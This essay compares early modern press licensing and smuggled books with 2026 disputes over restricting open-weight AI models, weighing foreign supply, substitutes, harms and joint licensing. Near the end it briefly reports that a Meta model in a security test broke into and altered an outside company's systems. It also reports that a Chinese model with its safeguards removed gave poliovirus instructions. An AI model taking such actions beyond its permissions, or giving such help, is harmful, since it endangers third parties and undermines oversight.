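John Milton's 1644 pamphlet *Areopagitica* opposed Parliament's revived press licensing and compared the policy to a man trying "to pound up the crows by shutting his park gate". Milton wrote that for licensing to work, Parliament would also have to list every unlicensed book already in circulation, hold foreign books at customs until someone had read them, and ban all imports from printers who often offended. He pointed to a royalist newsbook that reached Londoners every week despite the rules. Parliament couldn't stop its printers, even though they were in England, because they worked in Oxford, which the king's army held.

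Diderot made the border argument to the French book administration in 1763. In the same letter he asked for severe enforcement against foreign pirated editions, so that a foreign printer would lose more from one seized edition than he could earn from ten that got through. These positions are more consistent than they look, because pirates competed on price and could not absorb heavy losses, as the tariff of 1771 showed, while buyers of banned books paid extra for the risk.

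*When Gatekeepers Panic*, by the newsletter author amdatalakehouse, applies this history to AI, using the example of the *Encyclopédie*. Louis XV banned it in 1759, and Swiss publishers later reprinted it in cheaper formats. The piece argues that regulation "raises the price of access temporarily, relocates the suppliers permanently", and gives influence to whichever country declines to regulate.

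The *Encyclopédie* is an awkward example, however, because the French government stopped enforcing its ban rather than trying to enforce it and failing. Le Breton printed the last volumes of text in Paris, and officials chose not to stop him. The most successful cheap edition had the Paris publisher Panckoucke as a partner, and the French administration let it circulate. The newsletter also acknowledges three differences between books and AI: a model can act as well as inform, it saves an attacker time, and very few organizations can train the strongest models.

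Most people who make the argument about AI do not mention books. The researcher Nathan Lambert probably makes the strongest version of it in *6 months to live for open models* (2026). If the United States bans a model and China does not, he writes, it is still "VERY easy for a bad actor" to use it, so the ban stops only the people who obey it. He argues that a ban would also ruin the American companies that host and adapt open models, because their products depend on regular releases of better models. In July he expected Washington to ban or indefinitely delay stronger open-weight models within six months. Five months later it had not done so.

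The Next Web argues that restricting a capable model removes the capability only from "the people who follow the rules." Anthropic had made a similar argument in June, when it objected that other models could already do what the government feared from Fable 5.

### The letters of July and August

The launch of Kimi K3 turned this into a public dispute. On July 24 a large group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. DoorDash and Google signed, and OpenAI signed later.

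Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a company statement that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. Banning American businesses from using them would not reduce the danger of cyberattacks or biological attacks, he wrote, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Lambert makes nearly the same argument but accuses Anthropic of campaigning for rules that would protect its own sales. Amodei concludes instead that governments should require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and that the tests would have to be global.

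In an August 3 letter to the administration, five senators, including Adam Schiff, wrote that customers may turn to Chinese models if they cannot predict when Washington will cut off an American one (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators wanted Congress to set public standards for restricting a model, with a way for companies to appeal, and did not ask for fewer rules.

Commercial interest explains some of these positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. Lawfare repeats an Axios source's claim that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. That claim comes from one anonymous source, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models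 to stay available* (2026) that having more models was a good thing. Diderot also wrote on behalf of a commercial interest, the booksellers, but his argument still has to be answered.

### Who disputes it

Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the fullest reply. He opposes banning open-weight models as a category, but wants every capable model to undergo a safety review and those that fail to be banned. The objection that only outlaws will have banned models is also made against gun control, he notes, yet many governments have banned guns and made people safer. He argues that an American ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and that banned models would survive underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look for them. He writes that "the enforcement problem is not open weight AI models" but companies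 and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes addressing it through cooperation with other countries, above all China.

Guns are a poor comparison because each one has to cross the border, like a book. MacCarthy also mentions child sexual abuse images, which are a closer comparison because they are files. Possessing them is a crime in most of the world, and police forces work together against them, so that example supports joint rules better than national ones. His other example, copyright infringement, supports his opponents' argument.

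Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law, studied the regulation of the English press and drew a different lesson for AI. According to McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025), he found that a wide range of people had to take part in regulation to prevent monopoly and censorship. His lesson concerns who should write the rules, and it could be right whether or not people can get around those rules through foreign suppliers.

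### Does a restriction create foreign supply?

Offshore printers lived on the demand that French rules created, and the STN stopped sending books when France made the trade unprofitable.

Open-weight developers were not responding to an American restriction in the same way. Chinese models were ahead on OpenRouter before the June order, which came too late to have prompted GLM-5.2. Developers earn nothing directly from downloads, so demand from people cut off from American models gives them little extra reason to publish. Moonshot may also have had a practical reason to publish its weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away.

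This supply would therefore continue even if Washington dropped every restriction, but it could end if investors lost patience, cloud income disappointed, or Beijing refused export permission. A printer in Lausanne faced none of these risks. Kristian Stout, writing in Truth on the Market, doubts that a lab that gives its models away could ever raise prices enough to recover the cost.

Stout also cites the best evidence that restrictions create supply in the long run, a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of a 2007 American export rule aimed at China. The rule reduced imports of the controlled technologies at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in those fields. An order that lasted 18 days could not have had this effect, though a standing export license requirement might.

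### Can the state keep it out?

France kept most foreign books out for about three years after 1783, then gave up because the restrictions were hurting its own provincial booksellers. This supports the border premise as stated, which is about how much harm a government will accept to keep a border closed, but not the stronger claim that no government can close one.

Blocking model weights at the border would be harder and less effective than blocking printed books, since there is no physical shipment to seize. A government can still influence the companies that would use the weights. The blogger onusoz (2026) reproduces a July post by Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, on how officials could discourage Chinese models without banning them: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." Ball added that too much risk would also scare off the big cloud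 companies, and startups would go to worse hosts.

Gomes expects restrictions to push people toward places nobody monitors, unless they have a supervised alternative. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in spring 2025, in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. A company counts toward that figure even if it suspects only a few people, so the survey shows that some employees get around workplace bans but gives little indication of how much use the bans prevent.

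Individuals can therefore get around national licensing by using foreign models, but large firms mostly cannot. Whether licensing fails depends on who the government is worried about.

### Is the foreign version a close substitute?

A smuggled copy of *Système de la nature* was the same book the Paris parlement had condemned, but Kimi K3 is only similar to the proprietary models it would replace. According to Lawfare, Moonshot itself said that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". Semafor reports that it also uses far more tokens than its American rivals, which reduces its price advantage.

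Chinese models are close enough to American ones at coding that many companies prefer them. But Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking in the British and American tests. On this evidence, a license meant to hold back ordinary programming ability would fail, while one meant to hold back the most advanced hacking would have worked for at least some months.

A weaker model can also be the better substitute if it refuses fewer requests, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. Safeguards can therefore push defenders toward foreign models even without licensing.

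### Who gets hurt?

People who say that restrictions harm American companies often mean different restrictions. In the Washington Examiner's *America can’t afford to restrict open-source AI models* (2026), Aaron Ginn, who runs a data-center company, objects to licensing the release of American weights. He argues that other countries would still want open models and would build on Chinese ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives this some support, reporting that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year and that developers had made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen alone.

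Stout objects to rules against foreign models, which would protect a few American firms from competition at their customers' expense. Requiring licenses for domestic releases hurts American developers instead. MacCarthy would apply one safety review to every model on the American market, so neither American nor foreign developers would get much of an advantage there. American companies could still lose customers in countries without such a review.

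The senators cite a Chinese lab's share price as evidence of harm, saying it roughly doubled after the June order. They don't name the lab, but Zhipu fits the description. Investors were also reacting to GLM-5.2, so the order can't explain the whole rise, and OpenRouter's figures suggest that Anthropic lost few customers. Schiff evidently doesn't think that licensing as such drives customers away. Four months after signing the letter, he announced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill.

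The harm premise also depends on comparing a license's harm with the protection it provides, and nobody has measured that protection. A count of lost customers therefore can't show that a license did more harm than good.

### If every supplier state but one adopts the same license

Suppose every place that printed books for France, except one, had adopted French censorship. The remaining place would have had to print and ship every copy of the banned books. The trade would have shrunk enormously if that place were Neuchâtel, a small town that gave way to French complaints. With the Dutch Republic as the supplier, French readers might have noticed little beyond higher prices.

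A country that holds out against AI licensing could supply the whole world by publishing a model once, but it must be able to train one. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. If China held out, licensing would achieve little, and the supply premise would be stronger than it is now, because Chinese developers would win every user who wanted an unlicensed model.

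If China and the United States both joined and France stayed out, only about a tenth of that computing power would lie outside the agreement, divided among all the other countries. Mistral could still publish models, but they would probably fall further behind, which weakens the substitute premise. Matching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so the holdout would reach it eventually. A joint license therefore depends much more on China and the United States joining than on every country joining, and even with both it would mainly delay the holdouts.

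### If the foreign model always trails by six months

Suppose a foreign developer always publishes an equally good model six months after an American company finishes one. A regulator can hold the American model back for as long as it likes.

| Months the regulator holds the model | Months when nobody can get the ability | Months when people can get it only from abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
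| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 |

The premise that users can turn to a foreign substitute is false for the first six months and true after that. The premise that licensing harms domestic companies is weak for short holds. In a one-month review, about as long as the American one, the company loses a month of sales but stays five months ahead of foreign competitors. A regulator that holds a model for a year gives those competitors six months with no American rival, and protects nobody during that time.

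If the foreign developer depends on distillation, a twelve-month hold delays its copy by twelve months too. Distillation seems to help Chinese developers without being their only method, so the hold would probably delay them by some period shorter than twelve months.

The value of a six-month delay depends on the danger. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give people time to see a threat coming and prepare. That helps with software flaws, which companies can repair in weeks if they know where to look. It helps less with an engineered virus, which Amodei thinks would take years to defend against even in the best case. A delay was least useful to the French crown, which had no defense to prepare against *Système de la nature*.

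### If one user with one copy can do the harm

A banned book could hurt a government only if enough people read it, so a censor could let some copies through and still get most of what he wanted.

A leaky restriction can be valuable even for uses of AI where a single success would be a disaster. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people want to cause a catastrophe with a model, and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If a restriction keeps the model from 90 of them, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

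A restriction reduces the risk only if it stops the right people. A rule that turns away 10,000 law-abiding companies but none of the 100 people it needs to stop leaves the risk at 63 percent. Amodei made this objection to a ban on business use. The border premise is therefore much stronger here, because influence over large firms matters little. But the harm premise is weaker, since preventing one catastrophe could justify large losses to domestic developers. In this case a government would have good reason to want control before release, but its own license would be least able to provide that control.

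Hacking attacks are frequent, but companies recover from most of them, and governments can tighten the rules as losses grow. Biology is the harder case. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked, and anyone following them would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

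Alexander is willing to wait even here. He writes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI would double the deadliness of such attacks before multiplying it a thousandfold, and that a government would ban everything after the first small attack. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that a small attack might not come first. Another problem is that the ban would come after the model had spread, so it could only prevent the release of stronger models.

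### What people conclude

Opponents of licensing, such as Ginn, rarely oppose all rules. Ginn would keep reporting of serious security incidents and controls on use in restricted countries, but would not require federal permission to publish weights. David Sacks, in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), warns against bureaucratic controls and companies seeking to capture their regulators. The case against licensing is strongest where the foreign substitute is good and the harm is tolerable, as with cheap coding models, and weakest where a single copy is enough to cause serious harm.

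Licensing jointly with other states is the most direct answer to foreign supply, and people who disagree on most other questions arrive at this idea. Lambert thinks that only a global agreement could limit open models, though he says the world is nowhere near one. Gomes proposes an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. On July 28, 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

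Early modern states never agreed on a common press license, partly because they disagreed about which books were dangerous. Geneva approved some books that Paris burned. Washington and Beijing would disagree about political speech in the same way, but neither wants someone to release a virus. Amodei thinks cooperation on that one danger may be possible. MacCarthy would add pressure by requiring a safety review for access to the American market. That would matter to Moonshot, which earns money from American customers, and much less to a lab with no business there.

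Stout prefers to regulate use. Companies that provide access to models can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests, so he would make them responsible for detecting abuse. England took a similar approach to books after 1695. Such rules suit models that most people can reach only through a host. They do little about someone running Qwen3.8 27B on a home computer, and punishment after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Gomes would put safeguards in the chips to record training runs and limit unapproved work, but he acknowledges that the many older chips already in use are a problem.

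Lambert also wants an American company to soon release an open model as good as the Chinese ones. Diderot made a similar argument when he asked officials to tolerate more books. He wrote that an author would accept almost any change the censor requested if he could print near home and correct his own proofs. An American official would have similar influence over Meta, but this would only help with people who chose Meta's model, and an attacker would have no reason to choose it.

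Ball objects that open-weight models discourage companies from investing in the next generation, because customers can get something nearly as good for free. Stout replies that Linux, the free operating system, did not end investment in software, and became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. But volunteers and companies could improve Linux gradually, while a new frontier model takes a very large investment before anyone can use it. Ball's worry seems better founded for companies that train models than for those that build on them.

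A country can have its own open models and still review them before release. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. During a security test, the previous version, which was closed, had got into an outside company's systems and altered them. MacCarthy saw no reason to exempt the new model from review just because its weights would be public.
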